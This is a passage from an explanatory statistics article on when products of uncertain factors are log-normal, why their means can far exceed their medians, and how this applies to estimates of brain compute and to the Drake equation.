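| 1, 1, 2 (the brain) | −0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 2 | −1.19 |
| Ten equal widths | −0.12 |

Two equally wide factors would also give −0.6. By this measure, the product of the brain's three factors is only as close to log-normal as a product of two equally wide factors, because FLOPs per spike accounts for two-thirds of the variance. When one factor is 20 times as wide as the others, the product's distribution is almost as flat as that factor's.

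The next table shows how an excess kurtosis of −0.6 affects the estimate of brain compute if Carlsmith's ranges are hard limits. It compares the exact distribution of the product with a log-normal that has the same median and σ (0.71).

| Percentile | Exact product, FLOP/s | Matching log-normal, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 1.43 × 10¹⁶ | 1.46 × 10¹⁶ |
| 99th | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 99.9th | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
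| Maximum | 10¹⁷ | None |

The two distributions nearly agree at the 95th percentile, so the log-normal is adequate for a 90% interval. But its 99.9th percentile is too high by a factor of 2.6. It also assigns a probability of about 1 in 430 to products above 10¹⁷, which the hard limits rule out.

A dominant factor can also make a log-normal a poor fit in the middle of the distribution. Suppose someone thinks that a spike needs either 1 FLOP or 40, depending on whether the time course of the synaptic current matters, and gives each answer a 50% chance. With log-normals for the synapse count and firing rate, the product has two humps on the log scale, at 10¹⁴ and 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A single log-normal would peak halfway between them, where the true density is about a third of its height at the humps.

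A product approaches a log-normal distribution more slowly when the logarithms of its factors are skewed. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is zero for a symmetrical distribution. With n identically distributed factors, the excess kurtosis of the product's logarithm shrinks as 1/n, but its skewness shrinks only as 1/√n. Reducing the skewness by 90% therefore takes 100 factors.

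Even a product of 100 factors may not be close to log-normal if the factors share a source of error. Suppose the logarithms of three equally uncertain factors all contain a shared error that gives each pair a correlation of 0.5. The shared error then accounts for 75% of the variance of the product's logarithm, and with ten such factors it accounts for 91%. As the number of factors grows, the separate errors tend to cancel but the shared error does not, so the distribution of the product's logarithm comes to resemble that of the shared error, whatever its shape.

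### Why a good fit in the middle does not secure the average

In *Random multiplicative processes*, an introductory article for physicists, Redner (1990) contrasted how products and sums behave. In the standard example, a quantity starts at 1 and each step doubles or halves it with equal probability. The steps are independent and equally uncertain, so the multiplicative central limit theorem applies.

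The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. Each factor averages (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25, so the exact average after 100 steps is 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9 × 10⁹. The median is 1, because the product is as likely to be above 1 as below it. The log-normal approximation also has a median of 1, and its σ is 0.301 × √100 = 3.01 orders of magnitude. But its average is about 2.7 × 10¹⁰, which is 5.5 times too high.

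Comparing the probabilities of different numbers of doublings shows where the error comes from.

| Doublings out of 100 | Final value | Exact probability | Bell-curve approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.0796 | 0.0798 |
| 58 | 65,536 | 0.0223 | 0.0222 |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 85 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² |

The approximation is very accurate for ordinary results but overstates the chance of 85 doublings ninefold. This error is tiny in absolute terms, so it would not matter for a 90% interval. It matters for the average because each probability is multiplied by the final value, which is enormous for the rare results. About 98% of the exact average comes from runs with at least 72 doublings, although only 1 run in 160,000 has that many.

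Shalizi (2009) explains the mismatch in a university lecture, *How the Distributions Got Their Tails*. The central limit theorem approximates the distribution of the average of the n logarithms. To recover the product, we multiply that average by n and take the exponential, which can turn a small error in this approximation into a large one. The centre of the distribution therefore becomes log-normal much faster than the tails.

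Monte Carlo simulation doesn't easily solve the problem. More than half of simulations with 100,000 runs would include no run with 72 doublings, and the simulated average would usually be far too low. *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page that shares its title with Redner's article, warns that simulated averages fluctuate greatly as more rare events turn up, and settle only once the simulation has sampled enough of them. Multiplying the exact averages of the factors is much safer here.

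With only a few factors, the log-normal approximation overestimates the average modestly, by 5% after three doubling-or-halving steps and 19% after ten. For the brain estimate with log-uniform factors, the exact average is 3.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the matching log-normal gives 3.8 × 10¹⁵. This error of about 15% is far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

The log-normal approximation is less accurate for quantities that depend more heavily on the tails. One such quantity is the average of the square, which is needed to calculate an ordinary standard deviation. In an example from *Line element stretching*, Young's (2009) lecture notes on how fluids mix, its exact value after ten steps is about 1,900, while the log-normal approximation gives about 15,000.

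### Adding products together

Carlsmith's full formula adds budgets for synapses, firing decisions, learning and other signalling mechanisms. The other mechanisms include signals from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and direct electrical connections between neurons. Even if every budget is log-normal, their sum is not, because the logarithm of a sum does not equal the sum of the logarithms.

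When the budgets are very uncertain, the largest usually makes up most of the total. Suppose three independent budgets are each log-normal, with a median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a σ of 0.74. The largest is on average 0.63 orders of magnitude above the second largest, a factor of about four, so it typically makes up about three-quarters of the total. The total is always between one and three times the largest budget.

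The largest of the three budgets has a median of 4.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a 90% interval from 5.6 × 10¹⁴ to 3.8 × 10¹⁶. Adding the three budgets' medians gives 3 × 10¹⁵, which is below the median of the largest budget alone. The interval is lopsided on the log scale, extending 0.97 orders of magnitude above the median but only 0.86 below. One high budget is enough to make the total high, but the total can be very low only if all three budgets are low.

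Romeo and colleagues show that the spread of the terms in a sum determines how much a few large ones contribute to the total. With a σ of 0.11 orders of magnitude or less, all the terms contribute about equally. By their formula, in a sum of a great many terms with a σ of 0.74 orders of magnitude, the largest tenth make up about two-thirds of the total.

A budget that is probably small can still determine the upper tail if it is uncertain enough. Suppose the budget for other signalling mechanisms has a median of only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s but a σ of 1.5. It then has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 10¹⁷, about six times the chance for a budget with a median of 10¹⁵ and a σ of 0.74. Carlsmith finds it plausible, though not at all clear, that synapses, firing decisions and learning account for the bulk of the computation. Someone can ignore the other mechanisms if they accept this, but not if they only think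 those mechanisms probably need little computation.

Sometimes the sum can go inside one of the factors. If transmission and learning both happen each time a spike reaches a synapse, their total cost is

spikes at synapses per second × (FLOPs for transmission + FLOPs for learning)

Most of Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate has this form. He multiplied 240 trillion synapses by 5 spikes per second to get 1.2 × 10¹⁵ spikes at synapses per second. At about 50 FLOPs each, these require 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A forecaster can put one distribution on the whole bracket and keep a simple product. This also avoids treating two separate budgets as independent when they use the same spike count.

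Engineers often replace a sum of log-normals with a single log-normal that has the same mean and variance. This approximation can work reasonably well in the upper tail, but near zero the sum's true distribution does not resemble any log-normal.

### Limits, zeros and probabilities

Hard limits on individual factors do not prevent the central limit theorem from applying, as the log-uniform example shows. A limit on the product itself cuts off part of the distribution, which matters only if there was much probability beyond the limit. For example, Anders Sandberg calculated in 2016 that the brain can perform at most 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second, by dividing its power supply of 20 watts by the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit at body temperature. Even if each operation could do the work of a FLOP, this limit is more than nine standard deviations above the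 median of a log-normal centred on 10¹⁵ with a σ of 0.74, so cutting the distribution off there would make no noticeable difference to a forecast.

A limit that acts during a long series of multiplications can change the shape of the whole distribution. For example, suppose a quantity doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3, but can never fall below 1. Without the floor, the distribution of its logarithm would drift downwards indefinitely and get closer to a bell curve. With the floor, the quantity settles into a distribution where the chance of being at or above 2 is 1/2, at or above 4 is 1/4, at or above 8 is 1/8, and so on. This is a power law, whose upper tail is eventually much fatter than any log-normal's. Sornette and Cont (1997) study this kind of process in *Convergent Multiplicative Processes Repelled from Zero*, and Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022) cover both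 lower barriers and added noise in their textbook chapter *Multiplicative Processes*. A forecast that compounds growth over many periods may have this problem, but the brain estimate doesn't because it multiplies only once.

A product can't be log-normal if one of its factors might be zero, because zero has no logarithm. Young's example multiplies ten factors that are each 0 or 2 with equal chances. The product is 1,024 with a probability of 1 in 1,024 and zero otherwise, so its average is 1, a value it never takes. The remedy is to state the chance of zero separately and use a continuous distribution for the remaining cases. In a sum, a zero doesn't affect the other terms. If glial signals turn out not to matter for the brain's performance, for instance, their budget is zero and the other budgets are unchanged.

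A product of probabilities cannot exceed 1. Suppose a project must pass three stages, and someone considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for each stage, independently of the other stages. The table compares the distribution of the overall success rate with a log-normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation on a log scale.

| | Exact product | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
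| Median | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| Average | 12.5% | 22% |
| Chance of exceeding 100% | 0 | 4% |

The log-normal is a poor choice here because the logarithm of each success rate is strongly skewed. If the probabilities are around 1 in 10,000 and uncertain by a factor of ten, they stay far below the upper limit of 1, and a log-normal can work well. NASA's analysts avoid the limit by using a log-normal for the failure rate instead of the probability.

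### Checking the shape, and what to use instead

Anyone who has simulated a product can check its shape with a normal quantile plot:

1. Take the logarithm of each simulated result and sort the logarithms from lowest to highest.
2. For each one, find the value that a standard bell curve has at the same percentile, such as −1.645 at the 5th, 0 at the 50th and 1.645 at the 95th.
3. Plot the logarithms against these values.

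If the product is log-normal, the points lie close to a straight line, apart from random scatter at the ends. The slope of the line is σ, and its height at zero is the logarithm of the median. For the brain estimate with log-uniform factors, the points form a curve that is nearly straight between the 5th and 95th percentiles and flattens beyond them. For the sum of three equally uncertain budgets, the curve is steeper on the right than on the left.

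It also helps to compute the excess kurtosis of the simulated logarithms. For 10,000 draws from a true log-normal, it is typically within about 0.05 of zero, so the −0.6 for the brain would be clearly different from what a log-normal would give.

These checks show whether the chosen inputs imply a log-normal product, but not whether the inputs are right. Real data can test the inputs, though mostly in the middle of the range. *The Log-Normal Distribution*, a textbook chapter, notes that extreme events are by definition rare, so even very large data sets contain limited information about their probability. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* acknowledges that a log-normal differs clearly from a power law and other skewed distributions only in the tails.

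When a log-normal is unsuitable for a factor, there are several alternatives.

| Distribution | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Log-normal | Being too high or too low by a given factor is equally likely, and there is no upper limit |
| Log-uniform | Every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely, and values outside it are impossible |
| Split log-normal | Each side of the median is half a bell curve on the log scale, with its own width |
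| Shifted log-normal | The quantity becomes log-normal after adding or subtracting a constant, such as a known minimum |
| Quantile-based | The stated percentiles are right, and some rule fills the gaps between and beyond them |

The choice between log-normal and log-uniform matters little near the median but more at the ends. Romeo and colleagues show that a broad log-normal is close to log-uniform near the median. Half a standard deviation from the centre, its density on the log scale is still 88% of the peak. At the ends, treating Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike as a log-uniform range rules out any value above 100, while treating it as the 90% interval of a log-normal leaves a 5% chance of one. A log-uniform distribution therefore suits limits from physics or arithmetic better than limits from judgement.

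A split log-normal suits a forecaster whose uncertainty is greater on one side of the median. For example, someone might accept a low firing rate because of the energy argument but still take seriously the experts who use 1 to 10 spikes per second. Their 5th percentile might be 0.1, their median 0.3 and their 95th percentile 3. An ordinary log-normal fitted to the 5th and 95th percentiles has a median of 0.55, nearly twice theirs. A split log-normal matches all three numbers, with a σ of 0.29 below the median and 0.61 above it.

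Quantile-based distributions can match any number of stated percentiles. A simple version joins them with straight lines on the log scale, so that values between two neighbouring percentiles are log-uniform. The forecaster still has to choose a distribution above the highest percentile. If the top 5% of firing rates are log-uniform between 3 and 10, they average about 5.8 and add 0.05 × 5.8 = 0.29 to the overall average. If they run from 3 to 100, they average about 28 and add about 1.4.

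## Why can the average of such an estimate be far above its middle value?

If Carlsmith's three ranges are the 90% intervals of independent log-normals, brain compute has a median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a mean of 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The mean is higher because a log-normal quantity is as likely to be at least ten times above its median as at least ten times below it, but the high values raise the mean far more than the low values lower it.

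The ratio of the mean to the median depends only on σ. The derivation is easier in natural logarithms, so let s = 2.303σ. The quantity is then its median times e^(sZ), where Z follows a standard bell curve, and the ratio is the average of e^(sZ). The density of Z is proportional to e^(−z²/2). Weighting each value by its density gives

e^(sz) × e^(−z²/2) = e^(s²/2) × e^(−(z−s)²/2)

The last term is the same bell curve moved s to the right, which leaves its area unchanged. The average is therefore e^(s²/2), and

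mean / median = e^(s²/2) = 10^(1.15σ²)

Because σ is squared in the exponent, doubling it raises the ratio to the fourth power.

| σ, in orders of magnitude | Mean ÷ median | Chance of exceeding the mean | Highest values that supply half of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 28% | Top 12% |
| 0.74 (the brain) | 4.3 | 20% | Top 4% |
| 1 | 14 | 12% | Top 1% |
| 1.5 | 390 | 4% | Top 1 in 3,600 |
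| 2 | 40,000 | 1% | Top 1 in 485,000 |

The last column comes from the shifted bell curve, which shows how much each value of Z contributes to the mean. The curve is centred at s, so half of the mean comes from values more than s standard deviations above the median.

A simulation can easily miss these rare values, as with repeated doubling and halving. With σ = 2, reducing the typical error in the mean to 10% would take about 160 billion draws, but 100,000 draws typically estimate the median to within 2%. For the brain, with σ = 0.74, 100,000 draws typically estimate the mean to within about 1.3%. The problem is therefore serious only for very uncertain quantities.

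### Multiplying averages gives the right average

When factors are independent, the product of their means is exactly the mean of their product, whatever their distributions, as in the doubling-or-halving example. The brain's three factors have means of 4.0 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.40 spikes per second and 27 FLOPs per spike, which multiply to 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. People sometimes blame the gap between the mean and the middle value on multiplying single numbers instead of distributions, but the problem with single numbers is that they hide the spread.

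*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates this with an invented example. Nine factors multiply to give the probability that a star has an intelligent civilisation, and each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives a probability of one in a billion, or 100 civilisations among the galaxy's 100 billion stars. If that probability were known to be right, the chance of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time. The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but the median in the second is only about 9.

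The result also depends on which single number someone uses for each factor. Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, rebuilt the main model from the same paper and found a mean four orders of magnitude above the "point estimate". Lumina had calculated the point estimate by multiplying the medians of the factors, which gives 2,000 civilisations. Multiplying the means gives 27.7 million, which agrees with the simulated mean.

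The rule does not hold for correlated factors. If every pair of the brain's factors has a correlation of 0.5, the median stays at 10¹⁵ but the mean rises to 1.5 × 10¹⁶, over three times the product of the means. It also does not hold for division. If a machine can do 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median estimate of how many brains it could match is 1,000 and the mean is about 4,300, but dividing 10¹⁸ by the mean for brain compute gives only 230.

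### What happens when the spread is itself uncertain

So far σ has been known, but a forecaster is usually unsure of it too. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that σ is 0.5 and a 10% chance that it is 2. The median is the same for both values. Compared with being certain that σ is 0.5, the 95th percentile rises only from 6.6 to about 10 times the median, but the mean rises from 1.9 to 4,000 times the median. Almost all of that mean comes from the 10% chance that σ is 2.

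The mean can even be infinite. This can happen when σ is estimated from data, such as the nine or so published brain estimates that Carlsmith lists. Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, a distribution that describes their beliefs before seeing the data, and update it. The standard priors for σ favour no particular scale, so they leave some probability on very large values. Averaging bell curves of every possible width gives a Student t distribution for the logarithm. It looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. Far from the centre, its density falls only as a power of the distance, which is too slow for the estimate itself to have a finite mean.

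A quantity whose base-10 logarithm is y equals 10^y, which grows faster than any power of y. The values therefore grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sum that defines the mean never converges. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount of data makes the sum converge.

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to calculate the expected value of uncertain future consumption. Geweke showed in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that small changes in distributions or prior information can make such calculations break down. CRRA, or constant relative risk aversion, is a common formula for how much people value consumption. Geweke's examples include log-normal consumption when people have to learn its parameters from data, as Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues explain in *On the stability of the CRRA utility under high degrees of uncertainty* (2011).

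Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, applied the idea to global warming. He asked how much consumption people should give up today for one guaranteed unit about two centuries from now. The answer depends heavily on futures in which climate damage leaves people very poor, because an extra unit would be worth most to them. It is finite if the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve with a known spread, but infinite if people must infer the spread from a limited number of studies.

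Major (2017), in *Bayesian Dragons*, an article for actuaries, found the same trap in insurance. His simulated average for an insurer's losses would not settle after tens of millions of draws, and he suspected an infinite variance. The actual cause was the difficulty of sampling 29 parameters at once, but the suspicion led him to a simpler model, a log-normal with unknown mean and variance, that has no finite average. In one of his examples, there are 11 observations whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.43 orders of magnitude. The mean becomes finite if the analyst rules out values of σ above some limit, but it then depends on the limit:

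| Largest σ allowed | Probability ruled out | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 0.25% | 3.8 |
| 1.68 | 0.06% | 5.4 |
| 1.94 | 0.02% | 11 |
| 2.17 | 0.008% | 36 |
| No limit | None | Infinite |

Eleven observations are too few to choose between these limits, but moving from the first to the fourth raises the mean more than ninefold.

### Ways to get a finite answer

A physical limit on the quantity guarantees a finite mean, and it is the best remedy when it is well established and close to the plausible values. A distant limit can still leave the mean far above the median. If the only limit on brain compute were the thermodynamic one of about 10²² operations per second, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the true value is near that limit would add about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to the mean, a thousand times the median.

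Weitzman needed a cap on damage, so he assumed that consumption could not fall below a floor, which he derived from how much people will pay to avoid a risk of death. If the value of a life is 100 times annual consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If the value is 1,000 times, which may be more suitable for the survival of a civilisation, the floor is 0.1%. In his formula, a unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much at the lower floor as at the higher one. He accepted that his results depended on the floor he chose and argued that other cut-offs have the same problem, because they replace infinity with a large number that depends on "artificial constraints or parameters that we really do not understand".

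Truncating σ assumes that the analyst knows how wrong the estimate could be. That may be reasonable when analysts have long experience with similar estimates. The insurance model that Major was trying to reproduce had such limits, so its average existed. However, the limit he examined was far beyond the range that held 99.99% of the probability.

Ñíguez and colleagues propose replacing the log-normal with a more flexible distribution, made by multiplying a bell curve by a polynomial. It can be lopsided or have fatter tails than a bell curve, and its average still exists after the distribution is updated with data. But far from the center, the bell curve shrinks faster than the polynomial grows, so choosing this formula determines the shape of the far tail without evidence about it.

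A forecaster can avoid the far tail by reporting quantiles, such as the median and the 95th percentile. These require only that the forecaster has the bulk of the distribution about right. In the example with two possible values of σ, the 95th percentile barely moved while the mean rose 2,000-fold. But quantiles do not give an expected cost, and they leave out the part of the distribution that may matter most to someone facing a possible catastrophe.

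### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake proposed a formula in 1961 for the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Multiplying optimistic guesses for the factors gives a galaxy full of civilisations, but astronomers have found none. This conflict is the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where everybody was. Sandberg and colleagues argue that it largely disappears once each factor has a realistic range. These are their inputs:

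| Factor | Meaning | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars formed per year | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per system with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Fraction of those planets where life starts | 1 − e^(−r), with r log-normal |
| f_i | Fraction of those where intelligence develops | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
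| f_c | Fraction of those that become detectable | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | Log-uniform, 100 to 10¹⁰ |

For the origin of life, r is the average number of times life would start on a habitable planet. Its median is 1 and its σ is 50 orders of magnitude, a spread that reflects ignorance about the chemistry. Life might need a thin film of the right ingredients or a whole ocean of them, which changes the available volume by 20 orders of magnitude or more. It might also require long molecules to form by chance, and the odds of that fall exponentially with their length. The paper uses 200 orders of magnitude as a reference range for r.

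The resulting distribution for N has a mean of 27 million civilisations and a median of 0.32. N has a 52% chance of being below 1, which the authors treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. N is an expected number, so the galaxy could be empty with N above 1 or occupied with N below 1, but they found that accounting for this changes the chance that we are alone by only about one percentage point. N has a 38% chance of being below 10⁻¹⁰, which would make us alone in the observable universe.

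The large mean and the high chance of an empty galaxy come from different halves of the distribution for r. In the upper half, life starts on most habitable planets. If it starts on all of them, N has a mean of 55 million, a median of about 3,000, and a 10% chance of being below 1. In most of the lower half, life is so rare that N is practically zero. The overall mean is therefore about 27 million, half of 55 million. The overall chance that N is below 1 is about 50%, because N is below 1 in about a tenth of the upper half and nearly all of the lower half.

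Even in the upper half, a few extreme cases supply most of the mean. Half of the mean for L comes from lifetimes above 5 billion years, which have a probability of under 4%. The upper limit on L is 10¹⁰ years because the galaxy has not existed long enough for a longer lifetime to matter. Raising the limit to 10¹¹ years would increase the mean for N almost ninefold.

The mean is also very sensitive to new evidence. If astronomers knew there was no civilisation within 18 parsecs (about 59 light-years), the mean in the paper's model would fall from 27 million to 78,000, but the chance that N is below 1 would rise only from 52% to 57%. A search of our neighbourhood can rule out a crowded galaxy, but it provides little evidence about whether the galaxy contains a handful of civilisations or none.

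Another approach in the paper relied less on its authors' judgement. It drew one published estimate of each factor at random and multiplied them. The mean of N was 53 million, the median was 100 and the chance that N was below 1 was 30%. Like a log-normal fitted to the published brain estimates, this approach could leave out doubt about assumptions that researchers share.

### Criticism of the inputs

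Most of the dispute is about the origin of life. Lumina called the range "implausibly large", since it makes life start either almost everywhere or almost nowhere, and tried several alternatives:

| Assumption about f_l | Mean N | Median N | Chance that N is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues' published result | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |
| Lumina's rebuild of it | 27.8 million | 1.8 | 48% |
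| Product of time, volume and a rate, each log-uniform | 8.9 million | About 10⁻⁶⁶ | 84% |
| Exactly 16% | 8.9 million | 500 | 17% |
| Between 0 and 1, mostly below 25% | 5 million | 170 | 23% |

The third and fourth rows are different forecasts, but they have the same mean because the average of f_l is 16% in both. In the third row, there is a 16% chance that life starts on nearly every habitable planet and an 84% chance that it starts on almost none. In the fourth, life is certain to start on 16% of them.

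Lumina could not explain why its rebuild differed from the published result. The likely reason is a difference in units. Lumina used a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, or about 22 orders of magnitude, whereas the paper specifies 50 orders of magnitude. Each version produces roughly the figures its author reported.

Lumina concluded that there is still a significant chance of an empty galaxy under less extreme assumptions, and the table supports this. The claim about the whole observable universe is less secure, because it depends on allowing that life may be extraordinarily rare. If f_l were log-uniform from 0.01 to 1, like f_c, the chance that N is below 1 would still be about 20%. But the lowest possible N would be 10⁻⁷, so the chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰ would fall from 38% to zero.

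One reason to reject that possibility is that life appeared early in Earth's history. Lineweaver and Davis argued in 2002 that this made it 95% certain that life starts on more than 13% of Earth-like planets. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objects that their calculation began with a uniform prior, in which every fraction from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Before any evidence is considered, such a prior gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the fraction is below 0.001. Sandberg and colleagues add that early life is weak evidence because intelligent observers may need so long to evolve that they could exist only on planets where life started early.

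*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) uses an even wider prior. It spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm, so exponents of −10 to −100 are about as likely as exponents of −100 to −1,000. If the origin of life is the main obstacle, this prior gives only a 15% chance that life has arisen on another planet anywhere in the universe. Because there is so little evidence about how life begins, the answer depends largely on which prior someone finds natural.

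Another objection is that the factors may not be independent. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) argues for a positive correlation between the probabilities of successive steps towards a spacefaring civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible causes, life spreading between planets and bursts of gamma rays that could affect many planets at once, and found a modest effect. Their result does not rule out a correlation from shared ignorance, such as a general tendency to overestimate how easily complex things evolve.

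Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, criticise the equation itself because it allows N to exceed the number of stars. They add a limit by assuming that a civilisation can arise only where there isn't one already. If λ is the rate at which civilisations arise at an empty site, divided by the rate at which existing ones die out, the fraction of sites occupied is λ/(1 + λ). The limit keeps the mean finite, but if λ is log-uniform over a wide range, the mean isn't typical, because the galaxy is probably either nearly empty or nearly full. For a range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the mean fraction is exactly one half, but the chance that the fraction is between 10% and 90% is under 10%.

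The newest criticism, by Baak and Snoek (2026) in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, uses our own existence as evidence, because the equation should count humanity too. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance that at least one exists is 1 − e^(−n). They exclude values of n below 0.051, which make this chance less than 5%. In their rebuilt model, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls from 26% to 2.4%, and the chance that we are alone in the galaxy falls from 48% to 32%.

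Their argument depends on a disputed premise, as they acknowledge. Kipping and Lewis hold that our existence is no evidence of how common civilisations are, because nobody could observe a universe without observers. Baak and Snoek reply that a hypothesis should be judged by how probable it made the evidence beforehand. A run of heads is evidence for a two-headed coin even after the coin has landed. Anyone who accepts Baak and Snoek's reply should largely drop the claim about the observable universe, but a one in three chance that we are alone in the galaxy would remain.

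### Which summary to use

The median is the best single estimate of a quantity's size when errors matter in proportion, so that ten times too high is as bad as ten times too low. It also suits questions about time when progress is exponential. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches brain compute depends on the logarithm of brain compute. The average wait therefore corresponds to the median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Using the mean instead would add about two doubling times to the wait.

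The mean is the right summary when costs or benefits are proportional to the quantity. If someone has promised to buy enough hardware to match a brain, however much that takes, at a fixed price per FLOP/s, their expected bill is that price times the mean of 4.3 × 10¹⁵. Anyone who reports a mean should also say how much of it comes from the top 1% of values and what limits the tail. If a modest change to that limit changes the mean several-fold, the mean depends more on the forecaster's choice of limit than on the evidence.

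Many practical questions are about a threshold, and neither average is enough to answer them. Someone with a 10¹⁶ FLOP/s machine wants to know whether it is sufficient, and under the three-factor log-normal there is a 9% chance that it is not. Someone who asks whether we are alone in the galaxy needs to know the chance that N is below 1, which can't be worked out from a mean of 27 million alone.

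## Is one log-normal enough for the brain, or is a mixture needed?

The three-factor log-normal gives brain compute about a 1 in 280 chance of exceeding 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, while Carlsmith gives it a 1 in 4 chance. In an appendix to his report, he puts 15% on values below 10¹³ FLOP/s, 30% on 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, 30% on 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, 20% on 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ and 5% on anything higher. Brain compute here means the fewest FLOP/s that could run a working model of the brain with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each doing roughly the same job as the original.

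These credences are much wider because they include doubt about which formula is right. A single log-normal can represent that doubt with a larger σ, while a mixture gives each formula its own distribution.

### Drawing a hypothesis first and a value second

Drawing a value from a mixture takes two steps:

1. Choose one hypothesis at random, giving each a chance equal to one's credence in it.
2. Draw brain compute from the distribution that would apply if that hypothesis were true.

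If every distribution in step 2 is log-normal, the result is a mixture of log-normals. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of brain compute. With k hypotheses, the density of x is

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

where the weights w are the credences, which total 1, and each fᵢ is a bell curve with its own centre mᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. A mixture averages probabilities, so it differs from adding up budgets for synapses and firing decisions, where every budget counts towards the total. In a mixture, only one hypothesis is true.

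Suppose someone is 75% confident in the formula that counts spikes and 25% confident in the formula in which every synapse updates 1,000 times per second. The first gives a median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a σ of 0.74. If each update takes 1 to 100 FLOPs, the second gives a median of 10^18.5 FLOP/s and a σ of 0.68. The mixture has two humps. Its average logarithm is 15.9, but values near 10^15.9 are not especially likely under either formula.

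The variance of a mixture has two parts. The distance from a value to the overall average is its distance from the centre of its own hypothesis plus the distance from that centre to the overall average. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because values within a hypothesis fall evenly around its centre. With m as the weighted average of the centres, this leaves

σ² = [w₁σ₁² + … + wₖσₖ²] + [w₁(m₁ − m)² + … + wₖ(mₖ − m)²]

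The first bracket is the average variance within the hypotheses, and the second is the variance between their centres. With two hypotheses, the second bracket simplifies to w₁w₂(m₁ − m₂)². In the example, the first is 0.53 and the second is 0.25 × 0.75 × 3.5² = 2.30, so 81% of the total variance comes from not knowing which formula is right.

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) forecasts when people might be able to copy a brain's workings one to one in software. The simulation first draws the level of detail that a copy would need, from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, and then finds the computation for that level. Sandberg used estimates of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a model that also tracks voltages and ion channels throughout each cell, and 10²⁵ for one that adds the chemicals of the cell's metabolism. A single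 step between these levels changes the requirement by three or four orders of magnitude, more than the width of the three-factor estimate's 90% interval. Because each level has one fixed estimate, all the variance in the simulated requirements is between levels, and the requirements form distinct lines on his charts.

### Two fits to Carlsmith's credences

Carlsmith's bands imply that 15% of the probability lies below 10¹³ and 75% below 10¹⁷. On a bell curve, the 15th percentile is 1.036 standard deviations below the centre and the 75th is 0.674 above it. A log-normal through both points therefore has

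σ = (17 − 13) / (1.036 + 0.674) = 2.34

m = 13 + 1.036 × 2.34 = 15.4

Its median is 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The table compares it with a mixture of two log-normals. The first has a weight of 80%, a centre of 14.7 and a σ of 1.9. The second has a weight of 20%, a centre of 19.3 and a σ of 2.3.

| Brain compute, FLOP/s | Carlsmith's credence | One log-normal | 80/20 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | 15% | 15.0% | 14.9% |
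| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 30% | 27.8% | 30.7% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 30% | 32.2% | 28.5% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 20% | 24.1% | 21.2% |
| Above 10²¹ | 5% | 0.9% | 4.6% |

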